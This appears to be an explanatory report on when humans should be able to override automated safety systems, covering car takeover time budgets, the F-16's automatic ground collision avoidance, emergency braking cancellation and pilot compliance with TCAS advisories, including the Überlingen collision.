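A longer time budget helps slow drivers, but Liang and colleagues argue that it can be too long. They propose that outcomes follow an inverted U. When the budget is shorter than the time a driver needs to take over, people overreact or crash. Outcomes improve as the budget grows past that time, reach a peak, and then decline gradually. Drivers who get a request long before they can see a reason for it may mistake it for a false alarm and ignore it.

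The curve is a proposal inferred from the direction of many findings, and nobody has yet measured it. Its vertical axis combines safety with comfort and efficiency. Liang and colleagues expect safety to stay high beyond the peak, so most of the decline represents annoyance and wasted time. If only crashes matter, the evidence that budgets can be too short is much stronger than the evidence that they can be too long.

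Liang and colleagues divide the budget into two parts:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is the time left for the manoeuvre after the person's first input. In the tabulated experiments, the recommended time budgets ranged from 5 to 15 seconds, with an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6 seconds. On average, then, the first input comes less than a third of the way through the time a good takeover needs.

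Drivers may take longer to act when they have more warning, so the buffer grows by less than the added warning time. In one of the tabulated experiments, raising the time budget from 5 to 7 seconds raised the average takeover time from 2.10 to 2.89 seconds, which used about 0.8 of the 2 extra seconds. Even with 7 seconds, a common choice in this research, drivers had a poor understanding of the traffic around them.

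Since drivers and situations vary so much, Liang and colleagues want cars to predict each driver's takeover time and set the time budget accordingly. The car might monitor the driver's eyes and hands as well as the traffic. That would help more with foreseeable takeovers, such as at the end of a motorway, than with sudden ones, because a car cannot warn of something it has not detected. To give 7 seconds' warning at 30 m/s, it must detect the problem 210 m ahead. Regulation 157, in the copy that MarkLines hosts, requires the system to be able to stop the car if the driver never responds, while allowing the driver to override it at any time.

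### Startle and the fast bad input

Startle is an involuntary reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a loud alarm or a violent jolt. The muscles tense and the heart rate jumps before the person understands what happened, and clear thinking may take several seconds to return. Surprise comes from a mismatch between what someone expected and what they find, and it can occur without anything loud or violent. An automation failure can easily produce both, since the person was relaxed and had reason to expect no problems.

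A startled person may act very quickly, without first judging the danger or choosing a better action. If a driver flinches and pulls the wheel so that the car accelerates sideways at 4 m/s² for one second, the car moves 2 m sideways, which is enough to put much of it in the next lane, and it is still travelling sideways at 4 m/s.

Researchers often stop timing a takeover when the steering wheel has turned by 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved by 10% of its travel. Liang and colleagues take these thresholds as signs of conscious control, but a flinch could cross them too, and the experiment could then record it as an excellent takeover.

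Several studies in Zhang and colleagues' collection found fast but hazardous responses, with severe braking or steering, when time was short or mental workload was high. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites an experiment by Sanghavi and colleagues in which people reacted fastest with 3 seconds of warning but most safely with 7. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving* (2025), which covers 51 studies, found that shorter takeover times were associated with harsher acceleration, more weaving within the lane and moderately more crashes.

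That correlation doesn't prove that fast reactions cause the harm, because people react fastest when a crash is closest, and a close crash is harder to avoid however they react. Urgency was associated with shorter takeover times in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis but with times about 37% longer in the later one. The safer conclusion is that takeover time is a poor measure of how well a person takes over. In the stopping example, a driver who reacts after 0.3 seconds stops in time by braking hard but may hit something else by jerking the wheel.

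### Takeovers on real roads

Wang and Zhou studied what happens in ordinary traffic after the first input, using 16,446 clips of drivers taking over from Level 2 systems. The clips cover 364 drivers and 99 vehicle models, and each runs from 10 seconds before the system disengaged to 10 seconds after. About two-thirds show a manufacturer's own system, and the rest show openpilot, driver-assistance software that also made the recordings.

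Most takeovers are routine, such as a driver braking for a red light. Wang and Zhou excluded takeovers that led to a turn, a lane change or a stop at a signal, and kept 6,206 reviewed events in which the car continued in its lane or behind another vehicle. In 65.6% of cases where drivers braked or steered, they began before the system disengaged, though typically by less than a tenth of a second. In many cars, pressing the brake switches the system off.

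In 2,031 of the events, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead at the moment of disengagement. Wang and Zhou found that in 78.5% of these events, the lowest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. Where drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

It is tempting to conclude that the drivers made things worse, but the result would look much the same if every takeover had been necessary. Drivers often take over because they are approaching something too fast, so the clips start with danger already growing. Braking also takes time to reverse the trend. If *s* is the gap, *c* the closing speed and *b* how much harder the following car is braking than the one ahead, the time to collision changes at a rate of

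−1 + *s* × *b* ÷ *c*²

The time to collision rises only when the driver's braking exceeds *c*² ÷ *s*, where *c* is the closing speed and *s* is the gap. For a car 30 m behind another and closing at 10 m/s, the time to collision is 3 seconds and the threshold is about 3.3 m/s². A driver who has built up only 2 m/s² of braking is already reducing the closing speed, but the time to collision is still falling by 0.4 seconds every second.

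The result also depends on which events are included. If the gap is still closing at disengagement, the problem is not yet solved. When Wang and Zhou included events in which the gap was no longer closing, the share of events with a lower figure afterwards fell from 78.5% to 62.5%.

The most important limitation is that, as Wang and Zhou say, their recordings cannot show what would have happened with the system left on. Some systems may have been about to brake harder than the driver did, while others may have been about to hit the car in front, so the recordings cannot settle whether taking over was less safe.

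Other results in the study suggest that the automation's behaviour prompted many of the takeovers. Wang and Zhou fitted a model to how people braked after taking over, then used it to simulate one second of human driving from the same starting point during the assisted approach. Drivers were more likely to take over when their car was closing on the one ahead faster than in the simulation. The link is modest, and adding this difference to a statistical model that already included the closing speed and the gap improved the predictions only slightly.

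The researchers also reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers by hand. In 323 of them, the car was rapidly closing on a vehicle in its path. In about 30% of those 323, the vehicle in the video was missing from the logged data, appeared there late or did not match it. This suggests that detection failed somewhere, but the recordings do not show whether the system controlling the car made the same error.

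The study does show that danger often continues to grow for a second or so after a person takes control. Wang and Zhou therefore want collision-avoidance systems to keep assessing the approach while the driver's braking builds up. If a car stops helping when the automation disengages, it does so just before the average time gap is smallest.

### Minutes in the air, seconds on the road

Stephen Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, told Scientific American that Tesla's comparison of its Autopilot with the systems airline pilots use in clear conditions does not account for altitude. If something goes wrong at cruising altitude, a pilot usually has several minutes to regain control, along with emergency checklists and the rest of the crew, while a driver has about one second when something appears in front of the car.

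The time available also affects whether a person can correct a mistaken response. A startled pilot with minutes to spare can recover, find out which mode the autopilot is in, try a correction and reverse it if it makes things worse. A car at 30 m/s covers 1.8 km in one minute, so a driver rarely has time to try a second correction. Good results from human backup in cruising aircraft are therefore weak evidence that it will work on a motorway.

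Pilots lose this advantage near the ground or near another aircraft. The F-16 test pilots had only about five seconds' warning of an automatic pull-up, and designers assumed that Boeing 737 MAX pilots would respond within seconds.

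## Overriding an emergency manoeuvre already under way

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) starts its pull-up so late that the pilot could no longer manage one unaided. The Air Force had tried warnings first. Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), told Air Force Magazine that the F-16 already had six systems for warning pilots about the ground, and that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. Warnings cannot help a pilot who has passed out, and some of the systems warned so early that pilots ignored them or switched them off.

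### How the system works

Mark Skoog directed the 1998 tests and then managed the NASA project that prepared the system for service. His slides, *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* (Skoog, 2009), rank the design's aims as first doing no harm, then staying out of the pilot's way, and last preventing collisions. Under the first aim, the system may act only when it is reasonably certain not to make matters worse.

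It works in six steps.

1. **Predict an escape.** The software simulates the recovery the aircraft could fly from its present position: a short delay, a roll to wings level, a pull of five times the force of gravity (5 g) and a climb. The 1998 version allowed for the fuel burned so far, the weight and drag of any weapons, and the computer's own processing delays.
2. **Scan the ground.** Satellite and inertial navigation place the aircraft on a stored terrain map. The software picks out the ground the aircraft might cross and keeps only the highest point at each distance, which gives a side-on profile of the obstacles ahead.
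3. **Compare the two.** The software checks the predicted escape path against the profile.
4. **Wait.** While the escape path still clears the ground, the system leaves the pilot alone, even if the aircraft is pointing straight at a mountain.
5. **Roll and pull.** The 1998 aircraft rolled at 180 degrees per second, then built up to 5 g at about 4 g per second. If it was upside down with its nose low, it first pushed the nose towards the sky.
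6. **Return control.** Once the aircraft is heading clear of the terrain, the system lets go. In 1998 a recorded voice told the pilot, "You got it!"

### Why it waits

Burns's team asked pilots to dive at the ground at many angles and found that they did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. The team therefore set the system to act when the pilot has 0.25 to 0.8 seconds left to react. By then, an alert pilot has almost always pulled up.

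"From impact" must be loose wording, because a 5 g pull out of a 55-degree dive at 530 knots takes about six seconds, and a pilot who began one 1.5 seconds before impact would die. The figure makes sense as available reaction time, which is how Skoog uses it. His test plan started with at least 4 seconds of reaction time and reduced it to 3, then 2, then no less than 1.5. He preferred to measure the margin in time rather than distance because a height that is ample in a shallow dive can be fatal in a steep one.

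Few people could act usefully in the time window the designers chose. *À la Mode* (Darby, 2012) reports that pilots most often took two seconds to respond to ground-proximity alerts. According to *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Certification Roadmap* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), US Air Force test teams treat a margin of more than 8 seconds as routine and one below 2.5 seconds as high risk. Below 1.5 seconds, the teams require a well-tested and trusted automatic recovery system.

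Waiting also keeps the system from interrupting the pilot unnecessarily. The Aviation Week writer who flew in the test F-16 crossed ridges and power lines at about 200 feet and more than 500 knots without an unneeded pull-up. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* found that test pilots' trust depended partly on the absence of such interruptions and partly on whether the manoeuvre resembled what they would have flown themselves. Pilots who trust the system in this way have less reason to resist the manoeuvre.

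### The 0.3-second override

The 1998 team flew more than 350 test manoeuvres in 29 flights. Testing over varied terrain and conversations with F-22 test pilots persuaded the team that pilots should not have the full override it had first given them. Skoog said in *Ground Collision Avoidance System* that even the slightest input in the wrong direction would take the aircraft below the minimum height the pilot had set. During high-g pull-ups, a 0.3-second override caused the aircraft to lose hundreds of feet.

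All of this rests on one interview. NLR's *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems* lists pilot override among the possible hazards of fitting such systems to airliners, but it repeats Skoog's words and cites the same account. Skoog was in a position to know, but he did not say how many runs went wrong or how hard the pilots had pushed.

The size of the loss is plausible, though. In the last demonstration in the Aviation Week account, the F-16 was 55 degrees nose-down at 530 knots when the system took over. An aircraft on that path loses about 730 feet every second. Pausing the recovery for 0.3 seconds would lose about 220 feet, and pushing the nose down would lose more. The recovery that day bottomed out 280 feet above the set minimum.

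A pilot can also ruin a pull-up by rolling, without ever pushing the nose down. Lift acts at right angles to the wings, so a 5 g pull with the wings level gives 5 g of upward lift. Gravity cancels 1 g, leaving 4 g to bend the path away from the ground. With the aircraft banked at 60 degrees, only half the lift points upward, which leaves 1.5 g after gravity.

The designers ended up treating each input according to what it does to the recovery.

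| Pilot's input during the pull-up | Response of the 1998 system |
|---|---|
| Roll or yaw | None |
| Pulling harder | Adds to the automatic pull, up to the limit on the wing's angle to the airflow |
| Pushing the stick with 19 lb of force | Switches the system off |
| Pressing the paddle switch on the stick | Switches the system off |

Pulling harder is not an override, since it helps the machine do what it is already doing, and it can help a lot. According to Air Force Magazine, the first pilot the system saved in service joined in and pulled 7 g. He levelled out 1,680 feet above the ground, roughly 1,300 feet higher than the autopilot alone would have managed. (Elsewhere the same article puts that recovery at just over 500 feet, so the gain is uncertain.)

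The off switch lets a pilot stop the system when its terrain data is wrong. LeClair and colleagues, whose team had worked on the F-16 and F-35 systems, write that nearly all the serious faults first found in the military versions came from wrong, corrupted or missing terrain data. A pilot in clear air can see that there is no mountain ahead, but nobody can check for a map error in half a second. The switch is therefore more useful against a system that keeps pulling up for no reason than in the first moments of a real emergency.

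### Why a late manoeuvre tolerates so little interference

Suppose the system acts with *m* seconds of available reaction time left, and the pilot's input delays the recovery by *d* seconds. The aircraft clears the ground only if *d* is smaller than *m*. For the F-16, *m* ranges from 0.25 to 0.8 seconds. At 0.25 seconds, a delay of 0.3 seconds causes a crash. At 0.8 seconds, the aircraft survives one such delay but not three. If the system had acted with 5 seconds left, the same input would hardly matter.

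The designers cannot add margin by starting the pull-up earlier, because that would interrupt pilots who were about to recover by themselves. In the inequality for when an override adds safety, waiting lowers *f*, the chance that a person overrides a safe action, because the system rarely does anything a pilot would object to. Waiting also raises *c*, the chance that such an override causes harm. The F-16 team accepted a high *c* and removed the inputs most likely to cause that harm.

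This reasoning applies only to manoeuvres that begin near the last possible moment. It does not justify locking a pilot out of an ordinary autopilot, where a delay of a few seconds is usually not dangerous.

### Aircraft and pilots saved

Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. An earlier AFRL article, which dates the latest confirmed rescue to July 2020, gives 11 pilots and 10 aircraft. Neither of the two higher counts is dated, so the current total may be higher. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes the F-16 system as still expanding but gives no newer figure.

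Crediting the system with a save means judging what would have happened without it, which is sometimes easy. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. The jet fell from over three miles to under 4,400 feet while the instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The student was less than four seconds from hitting the ground when the aircraft rolled upright and climbed. Even then, the instructor did not know whether the student had woken up or the system had acted until they watched the cockpit recording.

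It is harder to tell whether the system saved a pilot who was conscious, because he might have been about to pull up. But the system triggers so late that claims of a save are more believable than for most safety devices, since a pilot who has not acted with 0.8 seconds left is unlikely to recover in time.

The counts have bigger gaps, because they leave out crashes that happened with the system switched off and any occasion on which a pilot cancelled a pull-up. They therefore cannot show whether the off switch has done more good than harm. They also omit flying hours, so they cannot be used to calculate the rate of saves. Pete Mapes, an Air Force pilot and physician who reviewed the programme in 2003, found that the study behind an earlier decision to halt it had also left out flying hours. After adding them, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from pilots who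 reacted too late or were incapacitated.

Shapiro also reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups in 103 test flights without a failure. This is strong evidence that the manoeuvre works when the map and sensors are working. The true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.18% (at 95% confidence), and the testers chose the dives, which may not represent those in ordinary flying.

### Unneeded pull-ups in light aircraft

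A light aircraft has to start the manoeuvre sooner than an F-16 because its autopilot generally pulls less than 2 g and so takes longer to bend the flight path. LeClair and colleagues judged from limited flight tests that starting with 4 to 10 seconds to spare would be acceptable for a civilian pilot who was disoriented and unaware of the danger. That is long enough for an alert pilot to notice the manoeuvre, disagree with it and resist it.

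It is unclear how often they would have reason to disagree. The FAA sponsored two studies of software that NASA had developed from the fighter work, and their results support different conclusions. The second study is *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025).

| | LeClair and colleagues | Hook and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Test pilots flew with the system connected to the autopilot | The software processed recorded tracks of real flights |
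| Amount of flying | 53 flights, 61.3 hours | 8,241 flights, about 3,377 hours |
| Setting | Cruise, low-level flight and airport areas | Cessna 172s around Van Nuys airport, California |
| Result | Few unneeded activations, though pilots objected to some | 34.05% of flights had at least one activation, nearly all unneeded |

The recorded flights produced 6,757 activations, or two an hour. At that rate, the flight trial would have had more than 120, too many to call the system low-nuisance. The two studies used different versions of the software, which may explain part of the gap, but the kind of flying probably explains more. Most of the activations in the recordings occurred near runways, often while students practised landing and taking off again without stopping. The software was supposed not to activate inside a rectangle around each runway, but noise in the position data could put an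 aircraft just outside it. In one month's sample, 34% of flights had an activation, and about 60% would have had one without the rectangles.

The larger study also has weaknesses. The recordings contain position, height and ground speed but not bank or pitch, which Hook and colleagues had to reconstruct. A few activations came from false altitude readings, and others were warranted, such as those during practice emergency landings. Since no aircraft pulled up, the study cannot show how pilots would have responded. Still, a system that might take control on even one flight in ten would suit student pilots poorly, and Hook and colleagues warn that a pull-up during a landing could itself endanger the aircraft.

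The small trial has a different problem, because whether an activation counts as unneeded depends on who judges it. Some activations that the test pilots called nuisances met the existing formal standard for terrain warnings.

Protection was much less of a worry, since the system avoided the ground in 98.45% of more than 60,000 simulated emergencies. But it only protects pilots who leave it on. Plane & Pilot's *FAA Says Don’t Mute TAWS Alerts* describes a 2015 sightseeing flight in Alaska that hit a mountain in worsening weather, killing the pilot and all eight passengers. The terrain warnings were off. Pilots in several other such accidents had also silenced theirs, and many pilots complain that the alerts are a nuisance.

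So the F-16's restrictions do not apply to the light-aircraft system. It acts earlier than the F-16's, so a mistaken override is less dangerous. Pilots are also more likely to have good reason to override it, because it acts wrongly more often. LeClair and colleagues want the pilot to be able to disconnect it and take manual control immediately. They also want a distinct visual and spoken alert during the manoeuvre, partly so that the pilot does not disconnect it by mistake while the danger is real.

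### Cancelling emergency braking in a car

Automatic emergency braking in cars poses the same problem. Braking early will interrupt drivers who were about to steer round the obstacle, but braking late leaves little distance in which to stop. Regulators have mostly dealt with this by letting the driver cancel the braking.

UN Regulation 152, which covers emergency braking in cars and vans, requires a way for the driver to interrupt both the warning and the braking. Any "positive action" that shows the driver is aware of the emergency may interrupt them, such as operating the indicator or pressing the accelerator to the floor ("kick-down"). Each manufacturer declares which actions work in its cars, and these can include a sharp turn of the wheel. The US standard, FMVSS 127, adopted in 2024, sets performance requirements for braking tests. In the ordinary tests, the driver lifts off the accelerator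 within half a second of the warning, so a car can pass without ever braking while the driver is pressing the accelerator.

In the earlier stopping example, fast automatic braking stopped a car travelling at 30 m/s less than 5 m short of the obstacle. At its initial speed, the car covers 5 m in about 0.16 seconds. If the driver jabs the accelerator and cancels the first half-second of braking, the car hits the obstacle at about 13 m/s, even if it gains no speed in the meantime and then brakes as hard as before. The same interruption later in the stop adds much less to the stopping distance because the car is moving more slowly. As in the F-16, an interruption does the most harm near the start, which is also when the driver is most likely to be startled.

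It makes sense for steering to cancel automatic braking, because a tyre has limited grip to share between slowing and turning. If the limit is 8 m/s² and the car is braking at 7 m/s², only about 4 m/s² remains for steering. A driver who has seen an empty lane may need the brakes released to steer into it. Cars also sometimes brake when there is no hazard, and a driver who accelerates is then right to override the braking.

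Jessica Cicchino (2017), in *Effectiveness of Forward Collision Warning and Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems in Reducing Front-to-Rear Crash Rates*, found that cars with both systems ran into the back of other vehicles about half as often as comparable cars without them. These were ordinary drivers, so any harm they did by cancelling the braking did not eliminate the benefit. The figure does not separate out crashes that followed a cancellation. Crash records alone cannot show whether cancelling is harmful on balance, because they omit cases in which a driver cancels needless braking and drives on safely. Answering that question would require logs of every activation.

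### Anti-lock brakes and the wrong pedal

Drivers can also defeat an emergency manoeuvre without meaning to. Anti-lock brakes stop the wheels from locking by releasing and reapplying the brake pressure many times a second, and in many cars this makes the pedal shudder. A driver who has never felt this may mistake it for a fault and ease off. Someone who learned on older cars may pump the pedal, which was once good advice. Either response weakens the braking when it is most needed.

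Early crash data for anti-lock brakes were disappointing, and one suspected cause was drivers easing off the pedal during an emergency stop. In *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs*, Charles Kahane and Jennifer Dang (2009) found almost no net effect on fatal crashes in the United States. Fewer cars hit pedestrians, or other vehicles on wet roads, but more ran off the road. Non-fatal crashes fell by 6% for passenger cars. Drivers easing off the pedal cannot be the whole explanation, because running off the road has at least as much to do with steering. Anti-lock brakes keep the wheels from locking, so a panicked jerk of the steering wheel can turn the car when it otherwise would not have. Crash statistics also do not record whether the driver eased off the pedal.

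Brake assist, a later feature that is now common, treats a very fast press of the pedal as a sign of an emergency and applies full braking even if the driver presses too lightly. Like the F-16's pull-up, it adds to an input in the right direction, so it does not help a driver who releases the pedal.

A driver who means to brake but hits the accelerator will often press harder when the car fails to slow. Regulation 152 lists this hard press, called kick-down, as an example of an action showing that the driver understands the situation. The car cannot determine from the pedal alone whether the driver chose to accelerate or made a mistake.

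UN Regulation 175, on acceleration control for pedal error, resolves the ambiguity for one narrow situation. If a car is standing still with an obstacle close in front and the driver stamps on the accelerator, the system limits the power. Hardly anyone would do that on purpose, and the driver has no time to correct the mistake. A car that accelerates at 3 m/s² covers a gap of 1 m in about 0.8 seconds, while the UN's model driver needs 1.15 seconds to begin braking.

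Ignoring the driver also usually does little harm in this case. If the system is wrong, the car usually stays where it is, which is a nuisance in a car park but could be dangerous on a level crossing. At motorway speed, ignoring the accelerator could stop a driver from getting out of the way, and the driver is much more likely to have pressed the pedal deliberately.

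## Overriding collision-avoidance advice between aircraft

Auto GCAS and emergency braking act by themselves, but in most airliners the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) only advises the pilots. The other aircraft, unlike terrain or a parked car, may also be manoeuvring on TCAS advice, and that advice works only if the pilots of both aircraft follow it.

### How TCAS chooses a manoeuvre

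TCAS works independently of air traffic control. Its computer sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, and their transponders (the radios that identify aircraft to ground radar) reply with the aircraft's altitude. According to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, the computer uses the replies to work out each aircraft's distance, bearing and closing speed, and then the time until that aircraft is closest.

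Above 20,000 feet, TCAS issues a *traffic advisory* about 48 seconds before closest approach. The pilots should look for the other aircraft and get ready, but not manoeuvre yet, because the display is too imprecise to steer by. The resolution advisory comes at about 35 seconds. It is always vertical, and a basic one calls for a climb or descent of 1,500 feet per minute. The designers assumed that pilots would wait five seconds and then accelerate at 0.25 g, the same response that Espindle and colleagues simulated. From level flight, reaching the required rate takes another 3.1 seconds. If the manoeuvre isn't enough, TCAS can strengthen the advisory to 2,500 feet per minute or reverse its direction.

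When both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems coordinate, so one advisory is to climb and the other to descend. An aircraft with only a transponder gets no advice, and TCAS in the other aircraft has to adjust its advice to whatever the first aircraft does.

Suppose two aircraft in a coordinated encounter are flying level at the same height, 36 seconds from crossing. By a simplified calculation, an aircraft that responds as the designers assumed will climb or descend about 740 feet in that time.

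| First aircraft (advised to climb) | Second aircraft (advised to descend) | Height between them at the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Climbs | Descends | Nearly 1,500 feet |
| Stays level | Descends | About 740 feet |
| Descends | Stays level | About 740 feet |
| Descends | Descends | None |

A pilot who does the opposite of a coordinated advisory always goes the same way as the other aircraft, provided the other pilot complies. If both pilots picked a direction at random, this would happen half the time. Espindle and colleagues found a sixfold increase in danger for the milder case in the second row, in which the pilot ignores the advisory and continues as before.

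### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft. Both had been flying at 36,000 feet on paths that crossed at right angles. The main account is *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigator.

A controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. He was working alone while a colleague rested, which his managers tolerated, and he was dividing his attention between two workstations because of a delayed Airbus. Maintenance had disabled his main telephone lines and the visual conflict warning on his screen. Controllers in Karlsruhe got a conflict warning about two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to phone him. He needed to order one of the aircraft to descend by 21:33:49 to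 keep them properly separated, but he gave the order a minute after that.

| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing | Nautical miles apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory, just after the copilot left his seat for the lavatory | 9.9 |
| 21:34:49 | The controller starts telling the crew to descend to 35,000 feet, which takes him almost eight seconds | Level | 8.5 |
| 21:34:56 | The pilot pushes the nose down as TCAS issues an advisory to climb | Advisory to descend; the captain starts to comply about two seconds later | 7.1 |
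| 21:34:59 | The copilot points out the advisory; the instructor replies that the controller is guiding them down | Starting to descend | 6.5 |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his order and the crew acknowledge it | Descending | 5.7 |
| 21:35:10 | Descending at nearly 1,900 feet per minute | Advisory to increase the descent; the captain complies | 4.3 |
| 21:35:19 | Still descending | The crew report a TCAS descent, but the controller doesn't hear it | 2.5 |
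| 21:35:24 | Advisory to increase the climb; the copilot points it out again | Still descending | 1.5 |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet | 0 |

If either aircraft had stayed level, the other would have passed well below it. The Tupolev had lost about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision. Simulations for the BFU showed that the first pair of advisories would also have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them accurately.

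The Tupolev's crew had begun to descend before they could have reacted to the advisory, so they overrode it by continuing to descend. At 21:35:02 the pilot flying pulled back on the controls, and the descent stopped steepening. The BFU thought he was probably just adjusting the rate, though he may have been responding to the advisory or to the copilot. The controller then repeated his order, which ended the crew's discussion. The copilot, who had twice pointed out the advisory, had no official role on the flight, while the instructor who answered him was the airline's chief pilot.

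The controller also had older information than TCAS, because his radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds while TCAS recalculated the encounter every second. He received no automatic notice of the advisories. At 21:35:13 he told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was at 36,000 feet and ahead to their right, when it was actually ahead to their left and had already begun to descend.

### Rules that pointed both ways

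Both crews could have cited rules of the time to support what they did. One document from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, warned against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory. Another left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, but also required pilots to follow an advisory that conflicted with a controller's clearance.

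The Tupolev's manual was also unclear. It ranked correctly following controllers' instructions among the most important ways to avoid a collision and described TCAS as an additional instrument, but elsewhere it prohibited manoeuvres contrary to an advisory. Russian rules also required a pilot converging with another aircraft at the same height to descend if the other aircraft was on the left, as it was for the Tupolev. However, German rules applied at Überlingen, and the BFU judged that right-of-way rules had no practical significance in the accident.

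Training also differed. The Boeing's pilots had practised responding to advisories in a simulator, and their airline's manual prohibited manoeuvring against one. The Tupolev's crew had studied TCAS and practised in a parked aircraft, but not in a simulator. Neither of the two pilots at the controls had ever followed a real advisory.

The later international rule leaves much less room for interpretation. According to *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017), from the European air traffic coordinator EUROCONTROL, pilots must follow an advisory at once unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Stall, wind shear and ground proximity warnings take precedence over an advisory, but a controller's instruction does not.

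### What changed in version 7.1

Both aircraft at Überlingen had TCAS version 7.0. It could reverse an advisory, but not if the two aircraft were converging in height and stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically. The crews of two aircraft descending together could therefore keep receiving the same useless advice until they collided.

TCAS version 7.1 checks whether each aircraft is responding to its advisory. If one is not, TCAS reverses the advisory for the responding aircraft and changes the other advisory to match what the unresponsive aircraft is already doing. In a case like Überlingen, the Boeing's crew would be told to climb. TCAS makes this change only if at least 10 seconds have passed since the first advisory, giving the pilots time to comply, and at least 4 seconds remain.

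An early version of this change existed in 2002. The BFU reports a simulation in which this version reversed the advisories at Überlingen and gave the aircraft enough separation, assuming the Boeing's crew followed the reversal. The change makes the aircraft that is following its advisory give way to the one that isn't. It still depends on the complying pilot abandoning a manoeuvre they have just begun, and on the other pilot not changing their mind late.

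The other main change replaced a spoken advisory that some pilots misunderstood. "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" was the most common advisory in Version 7.0, accounting for up to two-thirds of the total. It always meant that the pilot should reduce the rate of climb or descent, but the wording did not include a direction, and some pilots increased the rate instead. They were trying to comply, so a stricter rule about following advisories would not have helped them. Version 7.1 changed the wording to "Level off, level off".

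### How often pilots follow advisories

When TCAS issues an advisory, the aircraft can send a message about it to ground radar. In a study for EUROCONTROL, *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) compared these messages with what the aircraft did next. They used a year of data from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. Of 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, they could score compliance for 1,032.

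They scored the responses in two ways. The strict method compared the aircraft's vertical speed with the speed the advisory required. The more lenient method allowed for how the aircraft was moving beforehand, five seconds of reaction time and a normal rate of acceleration.

| Response | Strict, at 8 s | Strict, at 12 s | Lenient, at 8 s | Lenient, at 12 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
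| Too weak | 24% | 17% | 31% | 28% |
| No response | Not counted separately | Not counted separately | 9% | 6% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 11% | 4% | 11% |

Most of the 34% probably comes from the scoring. Of the 348 opposite responses, 315 were to advisories to level off. Aircraft that received one were typically climbing or descending fast, averaging more than 2,100 feet per minute in the researchers' additional calculations. A pilot climbing at that rate who responded exactly as the designers assumed would still be climbing at about 650 feet per minute after eight seconds, so the strict method would not count that pilot as having followed the advisory. Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that the method exaggerates the number of opposite responses.

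By 12 seconds, slower pilots had had time to respond, and the share of opposite responses under the strict method had halved. There was no such improvement under the lenient method. The 12-second figures exclude advisories that had already ended, so they don't cover the same set of advisories as the earlier figures.

Advisories to climb or descend are more worrying, because at most about a third of pilots followed them, whichever method the researchers used. Pilots already moving in the required direction complied more often. Of 38 aircraft flying level when the advisory came, only 2 followed it even by the lenient method, and 24 did not respond at all. A pilot near an assigned height was about to level off anyway, whereas leaving that height means departing from the controller's clearance.

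The danger this caused is harder to estimate. In 84% of the encounters, only one aircraft received an advisory, so no second crew was following a matching one. The worst case in the earlier table could therefore have arisen in at most 16% of the encounters.

Michalski and Drozdowski also measured the vertical separation between aircraft as they passed. On the strict method, aircraft that followed an advisory to descend averaged 407 feet of separation, compared with 60 feet for those that went the opposite way, but these averages come from four and two cases respectively. For some advisories to level off, "opposite" responses ended with more separation than correct ones, largely because many of those pilots had levelled off late but safely. The researchers warn that their study is "not well placed" to determine directly whether poor compliance makes flying less safe.

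A EUROCONTROL review of 90 serious cases in which aircraft came too close en route suggests that not following a collision-avoidance advisory sometimes leads to danger. Seven cases were in the most severe category. In two of those, a crew had not followed an advisory, and only luck prevented a collision. The reviewers selected the cases for their severity, so the sample cannot show how often a refusal leads to danger.

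Some crews could not override collision-avoidance instructions because their TCAS could not give any. In a two-week sample of about 122,000 airline flights, Michalski and Drozdowski found that TCAS was not operating on 1.4% of flights. On another 0.6%, it was in a mode that gives only traffic advisories, which warn of nearby aircraft but don't tell pilots how to maneuver. They believe that most of the crews in this second group had selected the mode by mistake.

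### What pilots say about refusing

EUROCONTROL also surveyed pilots and received 3,800 responses from 90 countries. About 36% had received at least one advisory in the previous five years, and about 15% of those had not followed one. The most common reason was that they could see what they thought was the other aircraft. This accounted for more than 70% of the cases in which pilots had no valid reason for not following an advisory.

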